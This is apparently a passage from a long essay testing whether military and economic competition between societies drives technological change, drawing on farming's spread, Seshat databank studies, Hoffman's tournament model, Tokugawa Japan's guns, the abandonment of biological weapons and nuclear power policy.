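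Imitation requires people to see what they are copying. *Evidence of cultural group selection in territorial lobstering in Maine* illustrates this with gangs of lobster fishermen. Neighbours can see the antennas on a gang's boats, infer that it uses radios and buy their own, but they can't see its bookkeeping, so a good system might spread only because gangs without one tend to fail. Similarly, a general can inspect a captured gun, but the tax office that paid for it depends on habits and unwritten rules that even its own clerks may not fully understand. Copying the office also requires many people to change their behaviour together. So we might expect weapons to spread by imitation within decades, while the organisation behind them spreads more slowly and depends more on some societies outlasting others.

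People can also spread customs by migrating. Migrants who leave a failing society for a flourishing one weaken the first and strengthen the second. According to *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective*, most cultures that disappeared left living descendants, and small foraging cultures did not always disappear after meeting larger societies of farmers or herders. Counting only conquests would therefore miss much of how customs have spread.

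But imitation and migration also reduce the differences that selection depends on. If Esk copies Tarn's canals within ten years, canals can no longer affect which of them gets the ridge. Refugees may bring their old habits, and unless their hosts make them conform, the winning group becomes more like the one it defeated. Fast copying can spread a technology to every society in a region while making it very hard for a historian to show that any of them needed it to survive.

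### Military-economic adaptationism

The political scientist Allan Dafoe set out a more general theory of this kind in 2015. Scholars mostly use "technological determinism" as a criticism, but Dafoe thinks some determinist claims are right at large scales. He proposes a mechanism called military-economic adaptationism, in which military and economic competition limits which combinations of technology and social organisation can last. People may try many arrangements, but those that leave a society too weak or too poor will not survive among stronger rivals.

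Dafoe treats this as a special case of a broader theory, sociotechnical selectionism, which can also include theories that social groups shape technology to suit themselves. In Tarn, for example, the villagers' quarrels might determine who oversees the canals, while war with Esk determines whether Tarn has canals.

Whether an observer notices choice or selection depends on the scale of the study. A historian who studied Tarn in the year of the digging would find choices everywhere. The headman liked public works, the main channel bent to reach his brother's field, and an argument at a wedding led to the dredging rota. A historian who compared fifty ridges over a thousand years would find canals in nearly every valley and little sign of the headmen. Both would be right, and neither could refute the other by adding more examples from the same scale.

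This could make the theory too easy to defend. If someone points to a society that resisted competitive pressure, a determinist can always reply that the example is too small or too brief. To make a real prediction, the determinist has to say in advance what competition will decide and how long it will take. For example, they might predict that most valleys will double their grain production within five centuries, whoever runs the canals. Large databases of past states now make it possible to test such predictions statistically. Scale isn't enough by itself to produce states, since competition in New Guinea, a large island with thousands of years of farming and war, did not produce them.

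Kenneth Waltz, a leading theorist of international politics, argued similarly in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that states with no authority above them tend to imitate the most successful among them, particularly in military matters, so the major powers' weapons and even their strategies come to look alike. Waltz noted that states disappear much less often than business firms, so his theory relies mainly on the last of Schmookler's four outcomes, in which the same states remain but become more like the one they fear.

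Waltz and Dafoe would both expect rival powers to grow more alike, but Waltz mainly wants to explain how states behave towards each other, while Dafoe wants to explain the long-run direction of technology and society. Dafoe's theory also includes economic competition, which can affect a country that nobody threatens to invade. States can copy each other for reasons other than competition, so growing similarity isn't enough to prove either theory.

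A better test is whether copying speeds up when rivalry intensifies. Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that it should. States mostly use technology invented abroad, and they think leaders are more willing to help it spread when competition between states is intense, because falling behind would expose their countries to attack or coercion. If people adopted foreign technology only for comfort or profit, we would have less reason to expect adoption to speed up when governments become fiercer rivals.

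### From power to technology

Schmookler's argument is about power, which he says comes from political, social and economic organisation, ideology and the psychology of a people as well as from technology. Some of his examples are technological, such as ironworkers prevailing over people who have only copper, or riders over people without horses. But he also expects the warlike to eliminate the pacifistic, and societies with strong leaders to displace those with more local independence. The Nuer prevailed because of their marriage customs. The Turkana, herders in northern Kenya, have no central command, but their cattle raids average more than three hundred men because warriors punish cowardice among themselves.

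Military historians give similar warnings. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Trevor Dupuy and Technological Determinism in Digital Age Warfare*, Dupuy considered new technology crucial but did not think it had decided success or failure in battle by itself, with the hydrogen bomb as the one possible exception. Walton (2019), in *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war*, cautions that military historians can slip into deterministic explanations without noticing, and that soldiers and politicians often see technology as transformative.

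Power and technology may be only loosely connected. Suppose a valley's strength in war is the number of its fighters multiplied by how effective each one is. Tarn has 2,000 fighters and Esk has 1,000, all equally effective. Esk could match Tarn and save its pasture with spears that make each fighter twice as effective. It could also find an ally of its own size, or call up twice as large a share of its people. Selection would favour these options equally, because each doubles Esk's strength. If calling up more men is the easiest, conscription will spread and spears may stay as they are.

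Some of this gap depends on how technology is defined. Bostrom's broad definition includes conscription systems as well as spears. But no reasonable definition includes ruthlessness, high birth rates or a willingness to die for the chief. A process that mainly spread those traits could go on for centuries without making any society much better at anything except fighting.

The best argument that selection will come to act on technology is that most other sources of power run out. A valley that calls up a tenth of its people can double that share three times, to eight tenths, but cannot double it again. Alliances stop growing once every valley belongs to one of two camps. Birth rates have a biological limit, and more children need more food. Spears, crops and canals can keep improving for much longer. If the contest lasts many rounds, rivals that have used up the easier methods will increasingly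 differ in their technology, and selection will act on that difference.

This argument supports only a long-run tendency, and only where rivals exhaust the alternatives. Organisation may still leave much room for improvement, since people have kept improving armies, banks and bureaucracies for thousands of years. In any one war, or even any one century, the winner may win because of something that makes no lasting difference to what people can do.

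### Fast technology and slow selection

Modern technology changes too quickly for the elimination of societies to explain the spread of particular machines. If elimination takes at least several centuries to spread one useful trait, it can't account for the spread of the railway or the telephone. Germany copied HMS *Dreadnought* within a year, without any country being eliminated.

Imitation and precaution spread technology faster than the elimination of societies does, but governments that act as a precaution can misjudge the danger. Before 1914, for example, Europe's governments overestimated the advantage of attacking. Fear of elimination can therefore spread a technology that would not have saved anyone.

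Slow selection might also act on traits that outlast any particular machine, such as a willingness to borrow foreign inventions or an ability to raise money for war. Suppose one kind of state adopts every important weapon ten years before its rivals. Each weapon gives these states only a temporary advantage, but they regain it with the next one. If they start as a tenth of the population and grow 1 per cent a year faster than the rest, they will make up half of it in about 220 years. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued similarly that territorial states outcompeted empires and feudal lords because they were better at raising capital for war.

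This second reply is stronger, but it holds only if an advantage lasts for centuries and failure has serious consequences. States that lose wars today usually survive, and the economist Robin Hanson thinks selection among modern cultures has become weak. Also, once nearly every state has learned to borrow inventions and finance research, that ability no longer separates the states that survive from those that don't. A state that gave it up might still be conquered, but as long as none gives it up, the threat can keep every state investing in new technology without changing which states exist.

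## Does the historical record show competition driving technology?

Slow selection should be easiest to see in the spread of farming, which took thousands of years and left bones, seeds and DNA. Assadi uses it as the main historical example of a change that competition forced on people who would not have chosen it. For the example to work, farming must have made life worse in ways that people minded, and it must have spread because farmers displaced foragers rather than because foragers wanted to farm.

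### Farmers and foragers

The evidence that farming harmed health is good for some places and weak for others. Macintosh, Pinhasi and Stock (2016), in *Early Life Conditions and Physiological Stress following the Transition to Farming*, measured 407 adult skeletons from Central and Southeast Europe and found signs of stunted growth after farming arrived, followed by about 6,000 years of gradual recovery. According to the research survey in *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics*, body size fell sharply in some regions, but in many others farmers and foragers differed less in size, diet and infectious disease than researchers once thought.

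Farming's effect on population size is clearer. *Population Genetics and Signatures of Selection in Early Neolithic European Farmers* describes how surplus food let mothers wean earlier and have their next child sooner, so that populations grew exponentially even as disease became more common. But we can't tell from bones what people preferred. A family might have accepted worse teeth and more fevers in return for a store of grain or another child. Each step could have been attractive even if almost nobody would have chosen the eventual result. Assadi's claim is about the result, so this doesn't refute it, but farming looks like a mixture of the instrumental and competitive routes.

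Researchers have better evidence that farmers displaced foragers. *Tendencies in the Tempo of Prehistoric Agricultural Expansions* (Fort, 2025) reviews twelve large expansions of farming or herding in Europe, Asia, Africa and South America. Most advanced at about one kilometre a year, which Fort attributes mainly to farmers moving and having children, and less to foragers taking up farming.

The argument from speed uses a formula that the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1937. A growing population that spreads at random advances at 2√(aD), where a is its growth rate and D measures how far people move. Suppose farmers on the frontier increase by 2 per cent a year and settle 40 kilometres from their birthplace in each 32-year generation. Then D is 40²/(4 × 32), or 12.5 square kilometres a year, and the speed is 2√(0.02 × 12.5), or one kilometre a year. The farmers' growth and movement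 would be enough to explain the observed pace without much conversion.

Ancient DNA supports this for Europe. *Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating* (LaPolice, Williams and Huber, 2025) compared genetic data with simulations in which farmers could move, marry foragers or convert them to farming. In Penn State's account of the research, Huber estimates that only about one farmer in 1,000 converted a forager each year, and that conversion contributed about 0.5 per cent to the spread.

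Farmers could have spread this way without winning the fights over land that Assadi describes. Fisher's formula doesn't include foragers. In *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion*, Tsoupas and colleagues (2025) used the genomes of 67 prehistoric people to estimate that farmers had about five times the effective population of foragers (roughly, the number of people breeding), but inferred only limited competition between the two groups. Fort, however, thinks competition for space explains why farmers slowed down as they moved inland through Europe and met more foragers. Perhaps farmers mostly filled land that few foragers used, and met real resistance only where foragers were numerous. That is still selection, but much of it may have been peaceful.

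Some foragers also had a long time to decide whether to farm. *A genomic Neolithic time transect of hunter-farmer admixture in central Poland* reports that hunter-gatherers with no farmer ancestry were still living alongside farmers in north-central Poland as late as 4300 BCE, about a thousand years after farmers first settled there. This is what we'd expect if foragers disliked farming and could refuse it where the pressure was weak. *Paleogenomic Evidence for Multi-generational Mixing between Neolithic Farmers and Mesolithic Hunter-Gatherers* notes that the change to farming in the Baltic region was gradual and that farmers left little or no genetic trace. Foragers there evidently took up farming themselves, either to keep up with their neighbours or because they wanted the food.

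### Horses, iron and large states

The growth of states offers a test with more cases and more obvious conflict. *War, Space, and the Evolution of Old World Complex Societies* (Turchin, Currie, Turner and Gavrilets, 2013) simulates Africa and Eurasia from 1500 BCE to 1500 CE. The simulation divides the map into squares and starts with a small society in each farming square. Societies can gain or lose "ultrasocial" traits, which are institutions that hold large groups together but take resources to maintain. In the model, military technology spreads from the edge of the Eurasian steppe, the home of mounted warfare, and makes war more intense wherever it arrives. Intense war eliminates societies that lack these institutions, so large states should appear first near the steppe.

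The researchers then compared the simulated map with where large states had actually stood. The model accounted for up to 65 per cent of the variation from place to place, which is impressive for such a simple model. But *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* (Bennett, 2022) lists several ways the model departs from history. The model has pressure from the steppe starting everywhere in 1500 BCE, produces thousands of tiny, short-lived states that historians have no record of, and misses the sharp increase in the size of states after 600 BCE.

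An earlier model of Bennett's explained 60 per cent of the same variation by a different mechanism. States in it conquer land until they can't supply armies any further from home. The warrior class keeps growing, its members run short of land to live off, and civil war splits the state in two. The new states have their own capitals, from which they can reach territory too distant for the old one, so states spread. When two such different mechanisms fit a map almost equally well, we can't infer from the fit which of them operated.

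In the 2022 version, Bennett combined the two. Collapse and civil war still produce most new states, but very large states appear when they did historically only if armies become roughly twice as efficient, which happens in response to mounted nomads. Competition therefore explains the size of the largest states better than the spread of states in general. Bennett and Turchin's group both put cavalry into their simulations at a chosen time and place and followed what happened next, without setting out to explain invention.

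Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*, statistically tested competing theories of the state against each other. Their data came from Seshat, a databank in which researchers have coded the features of past societies, and covered 373 societies in 35 regions between 9600 BCE and 1900 CE. They measured what the theories try to explain, namely a society's size, the number of levels in its hierarchy and the specialisation of its government. They then asked which of 17 factors in one century best predicted these measures in the next.

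The strongest predictor was the arrival of iron and cavalry, followed by other military technology and the productivity and age of local farming. Irrigation, trade, money, class divisions and belief in punishing gods had no consistent effect. In each major region of Eurasia, empires of unprecedented size appeared three or four centuries after cavalry. The researchers also cite cases from elsewhere. In Hawaii, for example, several chiefdoms shared the islands until Western weapons arrived and Kamehameha I used them to unite the archipelago.

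These results support the competitive argument's claim that technology affects which societies grow. They can't show that competition produces technology, because the study used military technology to measure how intense warfare was. Turchin and colleagues reason that people pay for expensive armour when their neighbours threaten them, and they report a correlation above 0.9 between their weapons score and a separate measure of the severity of war. The reasoning is sensible, but a measure based on the assumption that threats lead to better weapons can't be used to test whether they do.

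Ringen, Martin and Jaeggi (2021), in *Novel phylogenetic methods reveal that resource-use intensification drives the evolution*, also find that changes in food production come early. They placed 186 nonindustrial societies on a family tree and inferred the order in which their traits had changed. More intensive use of resources, including farming, food storage and settled life, led to later increases in technology, money, writing and social ranks. They found no good evidence for the reverse effect, but they put the probability that it was positive at 0.77, so it remains quite possible. Their model had no variable for war, so war could have driven the intensification undetected.

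### What predicts better weapons?

*Rise of the war machines* (Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study using the same databank, addressed the question more directly by treating military technology as the outcome to explain. It recorded whether each society used each of 46 items, including metals, projectiles, armour, transport animals and fortifications, and combined the results into a score for each region and century. An item counted only if a society used it on a significant scale, whether invented there or borrowed.

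The best predictor of a region's score was its score a century earlier. The next best were the spread of iron and cavalry (with an effect of 0.047 on a common scale), world population (0.039), cultural similarity to well-armed societies, and closeness to the Silk Routes (0.027), the trade roads that joined East and West Eurasia. Farm productivity had a weaker and less reliable effect. The population, territory and administrative sophistication of individual states had no detectable effect, which surprised the researchers. Arabia, for example, had no large states in the early first millennium CE, but by about 300 it had adopted much of the equipment used elsewhere in Eurasia as trade tied it to Persia and Rome.

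This fits a theory in which societies within reach of each other rapidly copy whatever works. If weapons depended mainly on a state's own wealth and engineers, large states should have kept a lead. But places close to the Silk Routes were exposed to both foreign armies and foreign ideas, and the measure doesn't separate the two. Turchin and colleagues think both mattered, and they leave direct measures of competition, such as the frequency of external war, to future work. They also found that distance between regions didn't help predict their scores, which is a problem for the view that weapons spread mainly through fear of neighbors.

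The result for world population is hard to interpret because the figure is the same for every region in any given century, so it can't explain why Iraq was ahead of Peru. It can only follow the general rise over time, as would many other things that increased over the same ten thousand years. The researchers acknowledge that something correlated with world population might be the better predictor.

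All the evidence here depends on the quality of the Seshat databank. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of mathematical research on history, counted eight quantitative studies of social complexity, six of which used its data. The worst dispute over Seshat concerned religion. In 2019 Whitehouse, Turchin and others used it to argue in *Nature* that belief in gods who punish wrongdoing appeared only after societies had become complex. Beheim and colleagues (2019) objected that the first record of such a belief is likely to be later than the belief itself, and that even a minimal correction for this reversed the finding. Whitehouse and his colleagues retracted the paper. The Seshat team corrected the errors and expanded the data, and *Testing the Big Gods hypothesis with global historical data* reported much the same conclusion as before.

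In *Historians respond to Whitehouse et al. (2019)* (2020), a group of historians led by Edward Slingerland made a broader complaint about the coding in the Seshat database. For the middle Yellow River valley in China, they found that 110 entries on religion and ritual rested on only 16 separate observations, which research assistants had copied from one period to later ones. When the group's own experts coded 12 societies there, they agreed with Seshat in under a third of cases. Turchin disputes the charge of coding errors and points out that Slingerland heads a rival database.

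Evidence of weapons should be easier to code than evidence of belief in gods, because a bronze sword in a grave needs less interpretation than a hymn. Both problems could still affect the military results. Bows and leather armour rot, so archaeologists may date their first use too late, especially in societies without writing. If anyone copied entries on weapons forward from one century to the next, military technology would look more stable than it was, and a region's past score would seem to predict its next one better than it does. The dispute is a reason to repeat the analysis with independently collected data, but nobody has shown that it overturns the results.

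### Hoffman's tournament

A regression over centuries can't show what rulers were doing. The economic historian Philip Hoffman tries to explain this in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015), which treats early modern Europe as a tournament. Kings fought for prizes such as territory, trade and glory, while their subjects bore most of the cost. Suppose two rulers compete for a prize worth P. Each pays a fixed cost b to have an army and a tax system at all, and then chooses how much force, z, to raise. Each unit of force costs a ruler c, which includes the political trouble of taxing people. The chance of winning equals a ruler's share of the total force, so the first ruler expects to gain

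P × z₁/(z₁ + z₂) − c₁z₁ − b.

If each ruler makes the best reply to the other, together they raise P/(c₁ + c₂) units of force. But the ruler with the higher cost, c₂, will compete only if

P ≥ b(1 + c₂/c₁)².

Suppose the prize is worth 16 and the fixed cost is 1. If both rulers pay 1 for each unit of force, they raise 8 units between them and each expects to gain 3. If the second ruler has to pay 3 per unit, they raise only 4 units and the second ruler expects to gain nothing. At any higher cost, that ruler would stay out and there would be no war. The model therefore predicts heavy spending where rulers value the prize highly and can raise money about equally easily, and little spending by an empire far stronger than its neighbours.

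Hoffman then assumes that rulers learn by fighting. Each unit of force gives a ruler one random draw from the possible improvements, and the ruler keeps the best. Rivals copy it, and the next war begins from there. If improvements are equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, the best of 4 draws is worth 0.8 on average and the best of 8 is worth 0.89. Doubling the effort helps, but less and less as armies approach the limit set by existing knowledge. In 1400, gunpowder weapons were new enough that they could still be improved a great deal. Once rulers had made those improvements, further war would achieve little unless someone raised the limit, and Hoffman gives the growth of scientific and engineering knowledge an important role in the nineteenth century.

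In Hoffman's theory, war alone is not enough to improve gunpowder technology. Between 1500 and 1800 China was at war about as often as France or England, but nearly always against nomads, who were hard to hit with early guns. In Japan, firearms improved little once the Tokugawa shoguns had ended the civil wars. Indian rulers of the eighteenth century fought each other constantly with gunpowder weapons, but Hoffman thinks they had too much trouble raising taxes. Only western Europe combined frequent war, large revenues, heavy use of guns and easy copying for several centuries.

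Hoffman's best evidence comes from prices. In England, France and Germany, cannon, handguns and gunpowder became cheaper relative to other goods from the late Middle Ages onwards. Since wages and materials didn't fall in the same way, producers must have been making more weapons from the same inputs. Hoffman also estimates that successful shots per minute for each French infantryman rose about tenfold between 1600 and 1750, as muskets replaced pikes and became quicker to load. That is about 1.5 per cent a year, at a time when most industries hardly improved from one generation to the next.

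The prices show that weapons improved steadily, without relying on anyone's judgement about which armies were modern. They are weaker evidence of why weapons improved. The comparison between Europe and Asia involves only a handful of cases, and Hoffman knew their outcomes before he built the model. A theorist with several conditions to choose from can usually find one that each unsuccessful region failed to meet.

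### Weak empires and small states

The political scientist Jason Sharman rejects much of the history that Hoffman's model is meant to explain. In *Empires of the Weak* (2019), Sharman argues that Europeans had no general military advantage over the great powers of Asia before the late eighteenth century. Their overseas expeditions were small and looked nothing like the armies they used at home. They held ports and sea lanes, deferred to the Mughal and Chinese emperors, and depended on local allies. Epidemics also helped them in the Americas. They often lost when they challenged strong opponents on land, as in 1662, when the Chinese commander Koxinga drove the Dutch out of Taiwan.

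Sharman also doubts the mechanism. Victory has many causes, and they differ from war to war, so a defeated government may not be able to tell whether it lost because of its guns, its generals or the weather. If it draws the wrong lesson, it will probably survive anyway, because conquest is too rare to remove every badly organised state. Europeans before 1914 drew the wrong lesson about attack from Bismarck's wars, which gives this argument some support. But it applies better to copying whole military systems than to copying a musket that reloads faster, which soldiers can test on a practice ground. Hoffman's falling prices could also be real even if Sharman is right about conquest, since Europe's weapons might have been improving for three centuries before they made much difference in Asia.

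Within Europe, competition eliminated fewer small states than theorists such as Charles Tilly supposed. In *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State* (2017), the political scientist Scott Abramson mapped the boundaries of European states between 1100 and 1790. He found that small states continued to thrive well into the period when expensive gunpowder armies were supposed to have made them unviable, particularly where there were many towns. To test whether towns were the cause, he used random variation in climate, which affected how many people a place could feed but had no obvious direct effect on its borders. He found that towns led to small independent states.

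Small states may still have had to keep up with their neighbours. A rich city could hire soldiers and buy cannon, so towns may have made up for a state's small size. Competition might then have spread guns to states of every size without removing the small ones, as in Hoffman's model, where rulers learn and no state has to disappear. Turchin and colleagues found something similar over a much longer period, since a state's size did not predict how well armed it would be. Abramson's evidence is a serious problem for theories in which Europe's technology grew because backward states were eliminated, but much less of a problem for theories in which it grew because rulers feared losing their states.

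The political scientist Tanisha Fazal counted the deaths of states in *State Death* (2007). About a third of the states that existed at some time after 1816 have lost their independence, most of them violently. States that lay between two rivals were most at risk, even after allowing for how powerful they were. Poland is the classic example from before Fazal's period. Better technology can't change a state's location, so deaths caused by location add noise to selection for technology. Violent state death has almost stopped since 1945. When Iraq annexed Kuwait in 1990, a coalition reversed the annexation within months. Fazal credits much of the decline to a norm against conquest, which the United States had its own reasons to support.

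Technology has grown faster since 1945 than in any earlier period, although states have rarely been eliminated. If elimination were the main cause of technological growth, growth should have slowed. During the Cold War, fear led governments to spend enormous sums on research as a precaution against elimination. This explains rockets and nuclear weapons, but too little of what people invented after 1945 to support the competitive argument. Firms continued to go bankrupt, but mostly because customers preferred something else.

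### More people or more rivals?

Perhaps rivalry matters less than the number of people who might have a good idea. The economist Michael Kremer developed this explanation in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). A plough costs no more to invent if a million people will use it than if a thousand will, and a larger population contains more people who are clever or lucky enough to invent one. As Turchin and colleagues write the model,

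dT/dt = kNT,

where T is the level of technology, N is world population and k is a constant. Inventions also build on earlier inventions, which is why T appears on the right-hand side. If better technology feeds more people, so that N rises in proportion to T, population grows at a rate of kN. A world with twice as many people should therefore grow twice as fast. Kremer found that the growth rate of world population did rise roughly in line with its size for most of history, until birth rates fell in the twentieth century. Nobody in the model has a rival.

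Kremer also used a natural experiment. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas separated several populations that had similar technology. By 1500 the largest of the separated regions, Eurasia and Africa together, had about 4.9 people per square kilometre. The Americas had about 0.4 and Australia about 0.03, and their levels of technology ranked in the same order. But a larger landmass holds more societies as well as more inventors, so we would expect the same ranking if competition between societies drove technology.

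Tasmania, one of the smallest of these regions, seems to have lost technology altogether. When Europeans arrived, its roughly 4,000 people had no bone tools, fitted winter clothing or fishing nets, though archaeologists have found bone tools and fish remains from earlier periods. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, explained this with a model in which everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, but an occasional one is better, and a large population has more chances to produce one. The average change in skill per generation is

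β(ln N + 0.577) − α,

where α is how far a typical copy falls short and β is how much copies vary. Skill improves only if N is greater than e^(α/β − 0.577). If α is nine times β, the population needs about 4,550 people, so a skill would decline in Tasmania. If α is eight times β, it needs only about 1,670, and the skill would improve. Nobody can measure the ratio for prehistoric sewing, so the model shows how isolation could have caused the losses, but it can't confirm that it did.

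Critics doubt that Tasmania's simple tools were a failure that needs explaining. The anthropologist Dwight Read (2006) argued that they were adequate for the island's conditions, and that among foragers the complexity of tools depends more on environmental risk than on population. Vaesen and colleagues (2016), in *Population Size Does Not Explain Past Changes in Cultural Complexity*, objected that models like Henrich's assume an unrealistic kind of copying and that the archaeological evidence doesn't support them. In favor of a population effect, Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd (2010) compared the fishing tools of ten Pacific island societies and found that larger populations had more kinds of tools and more complex ones. The sample is small, but the societies lived in similar environments, which helps separate the effect of population from that of environment.

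Isolation cut Tasmania off from mainland rivals as well as mainland ideas, so we can't use its history to decide between the explanations. We need places where population and rivalry moved in different directions. New Guinea had plenty of rivals and little technological growth, which suggests that rivalry achieves little among small groups that exchange few ideas. In *The Gunpowder Age* (2016), the historian Tonio Andrade argues that Chinese weapons kept pace with Europe's during centuries of frequent war and fell behind during the long peace from about 1760 to 1839. China's population grew from about 200 million to 400 million over the same period. If having more potential inventors were enough, Chinese guns should have improved faster during the peace than before it.

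Prices offer another test, because a larger population should make all kinds of goods cheaper to produce, whereas military rivalry should mainly affect weapons. Hoffman's finding that weapons improved much faster than most other goods therefore supports the rivalry explanation. But watches also became much cheaper. The economic historians Morgan Kelly and Cormac Ó Gráda (2016) collected the values of more than 3,200 stolen watches from London criminal trials between 1685 and 1810, and found that the real price fell by 1.3 per cent a year, or about three quarters over a century. That is close to the rate at which French infantry increased their fire. Watchmakers also competed with one another, but only for customers who already wanted a watch.

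## Have societies under competition turned technologies down?

If rivalry forces technology on societies, a society that refuses something useful while its rivals adopt it should suffer for refusing. When a refusal lasts for generations and does the society little harm, the pressure to adopt that technology must have been weak. We need to know what each society gave up, how dangerous its rivals were, and what ended the refusal, since a change of taste and the arrival of a foreign fleet point to different causes.

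### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

The most famous refusal is Japan's rejection of guns. *Giving Up the Gun* (1979), by Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, describes how the Japanese adopted European matchlock guns after 1543 and improved them, for instance with a waterproof cover for firing in the rain. By 1575, according to Kirkus Reviews' summary of the book, guns had proved superior to swords and Japan's weapons were arguably ahead of Europe's. After 1637 the Japanese gave up guns for more than 200 years, until American warships arrived under Commodore Perry. Perrin took this as proof that people can control technology.

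Historians of Japan reject much of this story. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, presents the evidence Japanese historians have collected against it since the 1980s. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers owned more than 1,000 guns and the warrior class only 200. In parts of the Kumamoto domain, villagers' guns increased from 1,630 in 1634 to 2,173 in 1641, when Perrin thought the Japanese were abandoning them. Galindo García (2026), in *Tools and regalia*, cites an estimate of 150,000 to 200,000 guns in circulation under the Tokugawa shoguns, the military rulers of Japan from 1603 to 1867. Farmers used them to keep boar and deer off their crops, and samurai turned marksmanship into a martial art with its own schools and secret scrolls.

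Japan did stop improving its guns for military use. By 1643 the Japanese knew of the flintlock, which replaced the matchlock in Europe, but they never adopted it. Gunsmiths in Sakai, one of the main centres of production, made 3,883 guns in 1653 and no more than about 500 a year by 1700. Production there peaked decades after the last major war, when the government began to license guns for farming and hunting. Farmers wanted guns for their own purposes, so they kept them even with no rival to fear. Armies had wanted better guns because other armies had them, and they no longer had that reason once the fighting stopped.

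Rival warlords fought over Japan for more than a century before Tokugawa Ieyasu won control in 1600. He defeated his last serious enemies in 1615, and after the government crushed a rebellion in 1638 there was no major civil conflict for over two centuries. Japan's invasions of Korea had failed in the 1590s, and from the 1630s the shoguns restricted foreign contact. *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)* quotes the historian Conrad Totman's review of Perrin's book: "Guns went out of style because war ended." In *A Giant Step Back* (1979), a Dartmouth Alumni Magazine reviewer had similar doubts about drawing general lessons from a closed country at peace.

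To keep that peace, the shoguns made the regional lords spend long periods in the capital and leave their wives and heirs there as hostages. Guards on the main roads searched travellers for guns. The government paid master gunsmiths a stipend even when they made nothing, to give them less reason to sell in secret. Villages had their own quarrels over land and water, much like Esk and Tarn, and some had hundreds of weapons. But under an ordinance of 1610, a village that used guns, bows or spears in such a quarrel could expect the authorities to kill everyone in it, and Enomoto reports that villages held back for fear of the government's response. Within its islands, the shogunate came close to being a singleton, although the lords kept their own armies.

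By 1825 the scholar Aizawa Seishisai was arguing that Japan could resist foreign influence only by adopting foreign weapons. After Perry's arrival in 1853, the shogunate had to let the lords rearm, and two of the strongest domains, Satsuma and Chōshū, led its overthrow in 1868. Japan therefore adopted guns quickly when it had rivals, stopped improving them when it had none, and began again when rivals returned. Perrin's example of free choice is better evidence for the selection argument than against it. But it is only one case, and the shoguns' controls make it hard to say how far peace alone would have caused guns to stagnate. Japan also survived falling behind. It had to accept unequal treaties, but it kept its independence and caught up within a few decades.

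### Biological weapons

The United States gave up biological weapons in the middle of the Cold War, despite the threat from the Soviet Union. In November 1969 President Nixon announced that the country would destroy its stocks and restrict its research to defence, ending a weapons programme that had begun in 1943. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, banned its members from developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons, but provided no inspectors. A government that suspected the Soviet Union of cheating could complain to the United Nations Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

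The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, partly through a supposedly civilian organisation called Biopreparat. The programme employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed the deaths on contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after the senior scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected in 1989. Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme's existence in 1992.

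For about twenty years, the United States held back while the other superpower armed. In the first arming game, this is the worst result for the state that holds back. Yet the United States suffered no visible loss and has not openly resumed its programme.

One explanation is that the weapons weren't much use. Germs take days to make soldiers ill, the wind can carry them the wrong way, and some can spread to the attacker's own side. Jonathan Tucker, an arms-control specialist, attributes the American decision partly to such doubts in *A Farewell to Germs* (2002). But the American military had found in trials over the Pacific in the 1960s that germs sprayed from an aircraft could cover a very large area, and Soviet planners evidently thought the weapons were worth a great deal of money. Tucker also describes a worry that American research would show poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon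 of mass destruction.

Biological weapons added little to the security of the United States, which already had thousands of nuclear weapons. An attacker would have risked nuclear retaliation whether or not the United States could also respond with anthrax. If this is why the United States gave up biological weapons, countries without nuclear weapons should find them more tempting, and Iraq fits that prediction. It had signed the Biological Weapons Convention, but filled bombs and missile warheads with anthrax and botulinum toxin before the Gulf War of 1991. South Africa fits less well, since it had a small biological programme and nuclear weapons at the same time.

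The ban may also have made the weapons less useful. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* cites a strong taboo as well as the treaties, and notes that no country openly has a biological weapons programme. A state that has to hide a weapon can't use it to deter or threaten anyone. The Soviet Union therefore gained less from cheating than it would have from an open arsenal of the same size, though it could still have used the weapons in a war.

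### Nuclear power

Assadi's main modern example of a costly but widespread restriction is civilian nuclear power, where countries compete for trade and growth rather than survival. *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023), by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the likely course of artificial intelligence, compares four countries' policies. France turned to nuclear power after the 1973 oil crisis and came to generate 70 per cent of its electricity that way. Italy held a referendum after the Chernobyl disaster and had closed all four of its plants by 1990. In 2011, 94 per cent of Italian voters rejected a plan to build new ones. Germany decided on a full phase-out after the 2011 Fukushima accident and closed its last reactors in April 2023.

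The United States never banned nuclear power, but its regulators kept adding safety rules, sometimes while a plant was under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. No US reactor begun between 1978 and 2013 was finished.

To estimate what this cost, AI Impacts supposes that a fifth of American electricity, or 800 million megawatt-hours a year, came from reactors instead of coal. If looser rules made each megawatt-hour $20 cheaper than coal power, the country would save $16 billion a year. That is about 4 per cent of what Americans spend on electricity but about 0.06 per cent of national income. Even if the loss somehow reduced growth by 0.06 percentage points every year, the American economy would take more than 1,100 years to fall to half the size it would otherwise have been. If the reactors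 replaced natural gas instead of coal, there would be almost no direct saving.

Air pollution is a much more serious harm. By the same calculation, replacing that much coal would prevent about 20,000 early deaths a year. But a country can lose many people to pollution without giving its rivals much of an advantage, so competition puts little pressure on a government to save them.

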